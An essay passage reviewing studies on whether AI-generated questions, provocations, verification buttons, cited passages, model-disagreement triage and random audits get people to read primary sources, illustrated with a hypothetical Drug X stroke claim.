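The content of the AI's help can matter as well as its timing. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) ran an experiment with 628 people, reported in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*. Some got explanations of how the AI's choice differed from the one a person would probably make. They became better at making decisions on their own than people who got ordinary explanations, and their accuracy did not suffer. A question about Drug X could likewise address the likely misconception that lower blood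 pressure guarantees fewer strokes.

### Provocations

In *It makes you think*, Drosos, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) studied provocations, which appear beside an AI's suggestions and which users can skip. They asked 24 people to shortlist either charity grant applications or films for a family night of bad movies. An AI proposed factors for ranking the entries, such as how specific a charity's proposal was. Twelve participants saw a provocation of one or two sentences with each factor, such as a warning that a detailed proposal does not guarantee success. The other twelve saw only the factors.

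Most of the numerical comparisons showed no significant difference. People who saw provocations produced more varied shortlists, with a median similarity of 0.30 for charities and 0.55 for films, compared with 0.47 and 0.77 in the other group (1 means identical lists), but this could be chance. The two groups took almost the same number of actions in the interface, 155 with provocations and 152 without. The study was so small that it had only a 47% chance of detecting even a large effect on the questionnaires, so the lack of significant results is not evidence that provocations don't work.

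The evidence for provocations is mainly what participants said as they worked. One had not considered that a new charity may have had no chance to build a record of past performance. Another noticed that they had been assuming larger grants have proportionally larger effects. These are good examples of critical thinking, but the researchers acknowledge that they had an interest in finding it. They tried to compensate by looking for opposing interpretations, and discarded many of their initial themes.

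One questionnaire result suggests the opposite. Participants who saw provocations agreed less with the statement "I considered the possibility that the AI suggestion could be wrong", averaging 3.08 out of 5, compared with 4.08 for those who did not. They also agreed more that the system "provides security". Drosos and colleagues suggest that participants may have relied too much on the provocations themselves. The questionnaires had more than 30 items, so one or two differences of this size could easily be due to chance, but this is what one would expect if criticism makes an answer look as if it has already been examined.

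Participants also tended to skip provocations when they were in a hurry, or when the text reminded them of cookie notices and other warnings they routinely ignore. Drosos and colleagues rank provocations by how much effort they take to act on. Clicking a button to accept a change takes little effort, while leaving the tool to find more information takes much more. A question such as "Were people over 65 included?" is one of the harder ones, because the reader has to leave the chat and find a passage in the trial report.

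A devil's-advocate model would give the reader a counter-claim instead of a question. Drosos and colleagues relate provocations to earlier proposals for AI that acts as an antagonist. A counter-claim may disturb a complacent reader more than a question would, but it also gives them a second claim to check, and they can pick the more convincing side without opening the trial report.

### Questions for clinicians

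Doctors have more practice than most people at questioning a recommendation, and may need different prompts. In *Supporting Reflection and Forward-Looking Reasoning With Data-Driven Questions*, Fischer, Schraffenberger and colleagues (2026) interviewed six spine specialists about a prototype that displays questions beside predictions about treatments for chronic low back pain.

The specialists generally doubted that the questions would help them reflect. They already considered some of the factors, such as previous surgery, and thought others, such as the patient's age, less important. But they said questions could remind them to check something when they were tired at the end of the day, or could help inexperienced colleagues.

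One question was when the patient had previously had surgery, and on which part of the spine. The tool takes earlier operations into account, but one from 20 years ago may no longer matter. A clinician who didn't remember would have to check the patient's records or ask the patient. This is a good model for evidence appraisal because answering the question requires a specific fact that the AI's output does not contain. However, the researchers wrote these questions in advance, and six interviews about a prototype can't establish what clinicians would do with them in practice.

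Fischer and colleagues are also developing a version in which a language model writes the questions. A few of its questions mentioned variables, such as haemoglobin levels, that were not in the patient data. A conscientious reader could end up searching the data for them.

### Searches and verification buttons

*Iffy-Or-Not*, a browser extension, comes closest to connecting AI questions with what people then look up. It highlights possible fallacies on a web page, suggests searches and offers questions about the highlighted text. In *Iffy-Or-Not* (2025), 18 people each read two Reddit discussions, one with the extension and one without. They had to pick out dubious claims and write notes to help later readers. On average, they started 4.06 searches with the extension and 2.89 without it, and they viewed search results more often when they had the extension.

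The extension may well have encouraged people to look further, but the study's design makes this hard to establish. Participants were told to use the extension when they had it. Clicking one of its suggested searches counted as starting a search, and opening the extension's own summary of web findings counted as viewing results. The questions also came with highlights and ready-made searches, either of which could explain the increase. Participants were reading Reddit posts, so they had no single study to go back to.

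A verification button is a more direct invitation to check. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar had 477 people use a chatbot that gave them false health information. One example was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer, according to Penn State University's account of the experiment, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026). The chatbot's style was either more or less conversational. Participants also got a small warning icon, a button they could click to check the answer, a button they had to click to continue, or none of these.

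People found the chatbot's false answers more credible when it was more conversational. Nearly half of those given the optional button clicked it. Trust fell only among people who clicked a button, and a warning icon alone did not reduce it. This suggests that a question may do little unless it gets readers to act.

People who chose to click may have been more sceptical from the start. The required button avoids this problem because the researchers decided who got it, but McVerry describes the effect on everyone who clicked without separating the two groups. The chatbot's information was false, so lower trust was always the right response, and the experiment can't show whether the button would also have made people doubt a correct answer.

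The button led to a verification website that the researchers had built, not to the original source. A similar button for Drug X might lead to a page saying that the evidence does not support the claim. That would be useful if the page were right, but the reader would be trusting the page instead of the assistant and still would not have seen the trial report.

### Who decides to check

Unlike most of these experiments, the one by Yazan and colleagues recorded the web addresses that people visited. Its 199 participants answered six multiple-choice questions, such as which individual man-eating animal has killed the most people. Each question came with a chatbot's answer, which was wrong half the time, and participants could consult any other source they liked.

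In a study by Yazan and colleagues, some people checked regardless of the chatbot's answer and others never did. The decision depended mainly on what people already thought of chatbots. If that holds more widely, the people who act on a critical question may mostly be those who would have checked anyway. But the study varied only the chatbot's accuracy and warmth, and a question that names a specific gap might be harder to dismiss than a doubtful answer.

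People who consulted another AI tended to be more accurate, while those who searched the web did not. This is some evidence for asking a second model. However, participants chose where to look, so those who consulted another AI may have differed in other ways. General-knowledge questions also suit a second model because its training data may contain the answer. To correct the Drug X sentence, it would need access to the trial report or its contents.

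Yazan and colleagues cite five experiments by Aslett and colleagues in which searching online for more information about false or misleading news articles made people 18–22% more likely to rate them as true. A critical question that sends readers to a search engine could therefore make them more likely to believe a false claim if the results repeat it. A link to the relevant part of the primary source would avoid that risk.

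### The missing experiment

None of these studies randomly assigned people to receive AI-generated questions and then recorded whether they opened the primary source. Such a study may exist, but without one we can't tell whether the questions lead users back to the source.

| Study | What people received | Participants | Main outcome | Was source opening recorded? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danry and colleagues | Explanations framed as questions | 204 | Recognising flawed statements | No, only a stated desire to verify |
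| Buçinca and colleagues (2021) | Cognitive forcing | 199 | Accuracy and following wrong advice | No, there was no source |
| Drosos and colleagues | Provocations | 24 | Shortlists, actions, questionnaires and comments | No |
| Fischer and colleagues | Preset questions in a medical tool | 6 | Opinions in interviews | No |
| *Iffy-Or-Not* | Questions, highlights and suggested searches | 18 | Searches and views of results | Partly, because opened links counted as views |
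| Liao and Sundar | Warning icon or verification button | 477 | Perceived credibility | No, only clicks to a verification site |
| Yazan and colleagues | Warm or neutral chatbot, no critical questions | 199 | Accuracy and agreement with the chatbot | Yes, through web addresses |

Questionnaires about a chatbot can't show whether its questions lead users back to the source. *Tackling the Root of Misinformation by Teaching Laypeople about Logical Fallacies* (2026), which is about Socratic teaching, uses a questionnaire in which people say which of two chatbots challenged them more and which asked more explicitly for evidence. Their answers could help a designer choose between chatbots, but a chatbot can keep asking for evidence without its user ever looking for any.

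The missing experiment would not be technically difficult. Researchers could give people answers like the Drug X sentence, each with a working link to the trial report, and randomly assign some of them to also get a critical question. Some of the answers should be correct, to measure whether the questions cause needless doubt. The researchers would log who opened the report and ask everyone whether it supports the claim. A third group could get a pointer to the relevant passage instead of a question, which would separate the effect of being asked from the effect of knowing where to look.

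A study of whether AI-generated questions lead users to open sources would have to be much larger than the provocations study, because so few people open sources. Suppose each person sees one answer and 10% would open the source without a question, roughly the highest click rate in Ouyang and Narechania's study. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 20%, researchers would need about 200 people in each group. For a rise to 15%, they would need nearly 700. If only 1% opened sources without a question, as in Pew's browsing data, detecting a rise to 2% would take about 2,300 people per group.

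### Critical thinking or more delegation

Supporters of AI-generated questions argue that such questions restore some of the thinking that an instant answer removes. Danry and colleagues hope for AI that stimulates thought instead of giving information, and their results support this for judging logic. The value of a question also depends heavily on what the reader would have done without it. A reader who would have accepted the Drug X sentence without checking it loses little by being asked about people over 65, and might look this up.

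The opposing view is that deciding what to ask is a large part of evidence appraisal, so a model that writes the questions takes over that part too. A participant in the provocations study wanted to recheck the entire list in case they had missed something "because of something the AI didn't ask me". Few readers will be as careful. Someone who is given only the question about age may answer it and never wonder whether anyone counted strokes.

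Another participant said that the provocations let them think less about how to structure their data, but Drosos and colleagues observed that a provocation had made this person think about it more. People's own accounts therefore don't reliably show whether they are delegating their thinking.

The disagreement is partly about what the questions are for. Drosos and colleagues conclude that it matters whether the person or the software does the critical thinking, even if the result is good, because they want people to develop a lasting skill. A patient deciding whether to take Drug X might reasonably care only about getting the right answer. Delegating to a model would be fine for that patient if models reliably found the important flaws, but they still miss many.

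The two views also differ on what should happen when the questions stop. If the questions teach people to think critically, someone who has used them for months should ask, unprompted, whether anyone counted strokes. If people have instead left the asking to the AI, they should ask such questions less often than they did before using it. Drosos and colleagues saw each participant for a single 90-minute session, which is too short to show which happens.

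## Ways of working that keep people reading the source

A reader who is given a critical question still decides whether to open the source. Other arrangements change what the reader sees, who works first, or which items somebody has to check. Their designers mostly wanted fewer errors, and with some of them people need to read little of the source.

### What developers want their models to do

The simplest arrangement is for the model to make checking easy. It could quote the exact sentence behind each claim, state which parts of a paper it has read, and ask what the user needs before it answers. If someone asks whether Drug X prevents strokes, the model might reply that it has read only the abstract, quote its sentence about blood pressure, and ask whether the user has a particular patient in mind.

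OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gives wrong medication doses as an example of the mistakes a model can make even when it understands the task. To limit the damage, OpenAI wants its models to express uncertainty and give users the information they need to make their own decisions. It also wants them to ask clarifying questions when they might have misunderstood the request. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an update in August 2026 added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. If a user asks why Drug X prevents strokes, and that claim is unsupported, a model that simply explained the mechanism would reinforce it.

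In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic says it wants its Claude models to speak frankly, avoid hedging everything, and treat users as "intelligent adults who are capable of determining what is good for them". When appraising evidence, a model could respect the user's judgement by showing the source passage and leaving the conclusion open, or by giving a frank, confident answer that many users will accept without checking.

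Both companies acknowledge that their models don't always behave as intended. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) measured how often OpenAI's models follow its Model Spec. They ran 596 short conversations, each testing one of 225 points from the spec, and had GPT-5 Thinking grade the responses. GPT-4o complied in 72% of the conversations, GPT-5 Thinking in 89%, and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%.

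Guo and Wolfe caution against taking the absolute scores too seriously. The test had fewer than three conversations per point, too few to show much about any single behaviour, such as expressing uncertainty. The grader was also the model with the highest score, and it may have favoured its own style. More importantly for this subject, the test involved no users, so a model could comply perfectly even if its users would ignore every source it offered.

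These behaviours are also easy to switch off. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the commentator thezvi, lists the rules in an earlier version of the Model Spec, which classed expressing uncertainty and asking clarifying questions as "guidelines". OpenAI defines a guideline as a rule that even implicit cues, such as the context or the user's history, can override. Someone who always asks for short answers might therefore stop getting caveats.

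Trying to please users may have a similar effect. In March 2026, OpenAI announced that an update to one of its models would reduce "unnecessary dead ends, caveats, and overly declarative phrasing". Many caveats are useless, but users who don't already know that a trial did not measure strokes need to be told.

A model can also be wrong about what it has read, as AI reviewers in the Nature-family study sometimes were, so its statement that it found no stroke results is another claim to check.

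### Output that opens at the passage

Software can attach a source passage to every value instead of relying on the model to offer one. *EviSearch* (Ahuja, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that reads reports of prostate cancer trials and fills in a table with 133 items for each, such as treatments, patient characteristics and side effects. When a user selects a value, the paper opens at the cited page with the value highlighted.

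Before a value enters the table, a separate step called the attribution verifier reads the cited page. It has to work out its own answer before comparing it with the proposed value, because a number can appear on the page and still be the wrong one for the table, such as the number of patients who started treatment instead of the number randomised.

Every value in the test came with a page and a quotation, and the verifier reproduced 98.9% of them. However, the table's overall accuracy was 91.7%, only 2.7 percentage points higher than when the same model extracted everything in one pass without citations. The citations therefore did little for accuracy, and their main benefit would have to come from people using them to find errors. Ahuja and colleagues did not measure how many errors people found this way. The TrialMind pilot did involve people, but it had only two participants.

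Links help least with claims that something is missing from the paper. Ahuja and colleagues tried a stricter version of their system that dropped any value the verifier could not reproduce. Of the dropped values, 53% were correct, but the verifier had failed to find them. Likewise, a model may have missed something that it marks as absent from a paper.

When the model reports that a paper lacks some information, EviSearch makes it list the pages it read and what they contain on the subject. For Drug X, the model might list the page with the planned outcomes, the main results table and the table of side effects, and state that none of them mentions strokes. A reader could open all three in a few minutes, and could also notice if the model had skipped an obvious place, which a bare "not reported" would not reveal.

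### Genuine quotations that mislead

A link takes the reader to one place in the paper, but the decisive sentence may be somewhere else. Suppose the assistant claims that "Drug X lowers blood pressure in people with high blood pressure" and accurately quotes the report: "Blood pressure fell further on Drug X than in the comparison group." The quotation seems to support the claim. But the investigators excluded anyone with kidney disease, as they explain in the methods section several pages earlier. They might also mention in a footnote to the results that they left patients who stopped taking the drug out of the analysis.

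A reader who saw only the highlighted sentence would confirm the claim and could reasonably feel that they had checked it. The problem is harder to catch than an invented quotation because a search for the quoted words finds them in the source. A verifier that reads only the cited page can miss the problem for the same reason as the reader.

In *Evaluating AI-based Scientific Knowledge Synthesis with Epidemiological Systematic Reviews* (2026), researchers built AgentSLR, a system that carries out the main steps of a review in infectious disease epidemiology. Six epidemiologists examined samples of the records that gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, had extracted with it, and they often found problems of context.

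The experts considered 66% of the records of epidemiological parameters relevant to the review, along with 61% of those on outbreaks and only 40% of those on models of how a disease spreads. In the relevant records, between 77% and 83% of the details were accurate, depending on the type of record.

The model repeatedly failed to distinguish a paper's own findings from earlier work that it cited. For example, if a paper's introduction mentioned that a previous outbreak killed 40% of patients, the model could extract the 40% with an exact quotation, even though the paper's own data showed something different. The experts also complained that the model made little use of a document's structure and struggled with details that depend on the paper as a whole.

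Highlighting a value more precisely would not solve this, and might make it worse by narrowing what the reader looks at. The definitions in EviSearch's table specify the statistic, population, treatment group, time point and unit for each value, and looking for all five around a quotation seems a better habit. A reader who did this for the quotation about Drug X would have to go to the methods section to find out who took part.

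### Reading before seeing the model's answer

In the arrangements described so far, the model works first and a person checks it. Alagna, Prox and Hanisch (2026) reversed that order in *Acceptance and Commitment Therapy for Children, Adolescents, and Young Adults With Cancer*, a review of nine studies of this form of psychotherapy for young people who had cancer or had a parent with cancer, and for parents of young people with cancer. Two reviewers independently extracted the data from each study before cross-checking their work with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which also had the review's protocol and a chapter of Cochrane's handbook to work from.

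Alagna and colleagues chose this order to reduce the risk from hallucinations, the false statements that models sometimes produce. It also means that reviewers have to read the source, because they have no AI output to copy. The comparison afterwards can also catch human mistakes, which are common in this work. Ahuja and colleagues cite an audit of published reviews in which the auditors could not reproduce the extracted data for 17% of trials.

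A review that used one order throughout can't show how much the order mattered. The closest experimental evidence is the study of cognitive forcing, which tested three designs, including one that made people decide before they saw the advice. Taken together, the three designs reduced overreliance.

The experiments in *Evaluating AI-based Scientific Knowledge Synthesis with Epidemiological Systematic Reviews* seem to offer stronger evidence, from the stage of selecting papers for a review. When gpt-oss-120b screened the abstracts and then the full texts, it kept 81% of the relevant papers. When people screened the abstracts and the model screened only the full texts, the figure was 92%.

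But the same group of epidemiologists supplied both the human abstract decisions and the reference standard, so the human step could hardly lose a paper that was relevant by that standard. The model also kept 89% of the relevant papers without human help when it skipped the abstracts and screened every full text, though it then let in more irrelevant papers and took more than twice as long. Much of the loss therefore seems to have come from the model rejecting papers from their abstracts alone.

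The main drawback of working first is that it saves no time. The person does all the work they would have done without a model, then compares two sets of answers. The comparison can also introduce errors if the person replaces a correct entry with the model's wrong one because it looks more precise. To prevent this, they would have to check every difference against the paper.

People in a hurry may look at the model's answer before working out their own. Software could prevent this by hiding the model's answer until they have entered theirs. EviSearch already does this with the model that settles disagreements, withholding the other answers until that model has extracted the data itself.

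### Checking where models disagree

Few teams have time to check every value, so some systems direct people to the values most likely to be wrong. In EviSearch, two AI agents extract the same items separately. One receives the whole paper, including page images, while the other searches the text and sees only the pages it retrieves. If their answers differ, or a verifier can't reproduce a value, the item goes into a queue for human review.

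This queue contained 15.6% of the table's cells and 40% of its errors. Ahuja and colleagues calculate that reviewing it would raise accuracy from 91.7% to 95.2%. Reviewing the same number of randomly chosen cells would raise it to 93.0%.

The reviewer in these calculations is hypothetical and corrects every error they see. The two clinicians who checked TRoB-1's ratings corrected only 31% and 42% of its errors. If a reviewer corrected 40% of the errors in EviSearch's queue, accuracy would rise to about 93.1%. Checking a highlighted number is usually easier than judging risk of bias, so a real reviewer would probably correct more than 40%, but nobody has measured how many more.

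The errors outside the queue are a bigger problem. The reported scores allow a rough calculation of where the table lost accuracy. Cells could earn partial credit, so the last column shows percentage points of accuracy rather than the number of wrong cells.

| Type of cell | Share of all cells | Accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|
| The agents disagreed, or the verifier did not reproduce the value | 15.6% | 3.5 |
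| Both agents left the cell empty | 47.8% | 2.8 |
| The agents agreed on a value and the verifier reproduced it | 36.6% | 2.0 |

More than half of the lost accuracy was in cells that the queue would never have shown anyone. The empty cells are especially relevant to missing populations because, if both agents overlook the line about kidney disease in the Drug X report, their blank cells match and nobody checks them.

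EviSearch's agents and verifier all run on the same model, Qwen3.6-27B, so they are likely to share its misunderstandings even though they have different access to the paper. Models from different companies might share fewer misunderstandings, although AI reviewers from different companies often made the same criticisms in the Nature-family study. If two models both treat a fall in blood pressure as proof that a drug prevents strokes, they will agree on the Drug X claim, so nobody will check it.

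Triage can also reduce how much of the source people read. The review screen shows the competing answers beside the highlighted passage, and Ahuja and colleagues present it as an advantage that people can settle most queued cells "without navigating the source document". This is efficient for checking a misread number but less helpful for a misleading quotation, where the reader needs to see the rest of the paper.

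The figures also come from trials of one disease, and Claude Opus 5, rather than human experts, scored the answers. Disagreement between two models could reveal quite a different share of errors on other papers, or with a pair of models that make more of the same mistakes.

### Random audits

A random audit can find the errors that triage misses. Someone picks items at random from all the model's output and checks each one against its source, including those that look fine. Based on the reported figures, about 7.5% of the cells outside EviSearch's queue contained an error, so a random check of 30 of those cells would have had about a 90% chance of finding at least one error.

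An audit can also show how low the error rate is, but this takes many more checks. Suppose a team wants to be able to claim, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 1% of a model's values are wrong. If exactly 1% were wrong, each random check would have a 99% chance of finding no error. The chance that *k* checks in a row found none would be 0.99 multiplied by itself *k* times. The team needs enough checks to make such a lucky run unlikely, with a chance of 5% or less:

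0.99^k ≤ 0.05

k ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) = 2.9957 / 0.01005 ≈ 298.1

The team needs 299 checks without an error, rounded up to a whole number. Lijo gives the general rule for the number of checks, which is roughly 3 divided by the error rate the team wants to rule out.

| Claim, with 95% confidence | Error-free checks needed |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 10% are wrong | 29 |
| Fewer than 5% are wrong | 59 |
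| Fewer than 2% are wrong | 149 |
| Fewer than 1% are wrong | 299 |
| Fewer than 0.1% are wrong | 2,995 |

If the team finds a single error, it can't make the claim. To allow for one error, it would have had to plan 473 checks from the start. It can't plan 299, find an error and then continue to 473, because an unreliable model would then have two chances to pass. A model with an error rate of exactly 1% would pass this two-stage test about 7.6% of the time, instead of 5%.

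The calculation also assumes that the checker notices all errors. A checker who notices only 40% of errors would need 748 clean checks to support the same claim.

The sample also has to represent the work. With 133 items per trial, a team could get 299 checks from just three papers, but errors often cluster in papers that are badly written or unusual, so spreading the checks over many papers would be more representative. Finding no errors in participant numbers would also be no evidence about the accuracy of treatment effects, which models extracted much less accurately in some of the studies described earlier.

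Audit results go out of date when the model changes, and users may not know that it has. In January 2026, OpenAI unintentionally shortened GPT-5.2's reasoning time at the "Extended" setting, then restored it on February 4. An audit from December would not have covered the version people were using in those weeks. Teams that run an open model on their own computers can keep the same version as long as they like, which is one reason the AgentSLR paper recommends open models for reviews that need regular updates.

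At one minute per item, 299 checks take about five hours. That is reasonable for a team with thousands of extracted values, but the method doesn't help a patient who has a single claim to check.

### Rules for evidence synthesis

Professional rules can make some human checking compulsory. RAISE (Responsible AI in Evidence Synthesis) is a set of recommendations for people who build, evaluate or use AI tools for systematic reviews. Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence supported it in a joint position statement in 2025. The four organisations hold reviewers responsible for the finished review even if they used AI, expect human oversight, and want reviewers to report any use of AI that makes or suggests judgements.

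These rules make clear who is accountable if a model's risk-of-bias rating is wrong. They are less likely to change how carefully anyone reads, because a reviewer can accept responsibility for a rating after only glancing at it. Disclosure would be more informative if it covered who read each study, whether they saw the model's answer first, and how often they changed it. Alagna and colleagues report the first two. The third would help readers tell real checking from routine approval, though a low rate could also mean the model was usually right.

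### The Drug X claim, step by step

The steps below illustrate how several of these arrangements apply to the assistant's sentence, "Drug X prevents strokes in people with high blood pressure." They have not been tested as a protocol.

1. Write down what the trial report would have to contain for the sentence to be true. Here, that is a comparison of the number of strokes in the two groups, among people who represent everyone with high blood pressure.
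2. Open the report before asking the model anything else. Note who took part and what the investigators measured: adults aged 40 to 65 without kidney disease, and blood pressure at 12 weeks.
3. Ask the model to quote the passage that reports strokes and to state which parts of the report it has read. If it finds no such passage, ask where it looked.
4. Open each place the model names and read the whole paragraph or table, including the footnotes. Look at the table of side effects as well, because investigators sometimes record strokes there even when they did not plan to study them.
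5. Put the same questions to a model from another company, and return to the report wherever the answers differ. Check for stroke results even if the models agree, because the whole claim depends on them.
6. Replace the sentence with one that the report supports: "In a 12-week trial, Drug X lowered blood pressure in adults aged 40 to 65 without kidney disease. The trial did not measure strokes."

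A publisher that produces hundreds of patient leaflets a year could also audit a random sample of the finished sentences. A patient with only two minutes could skip to the second step, because the list of outcomes is enough to reveal the error about strokes.
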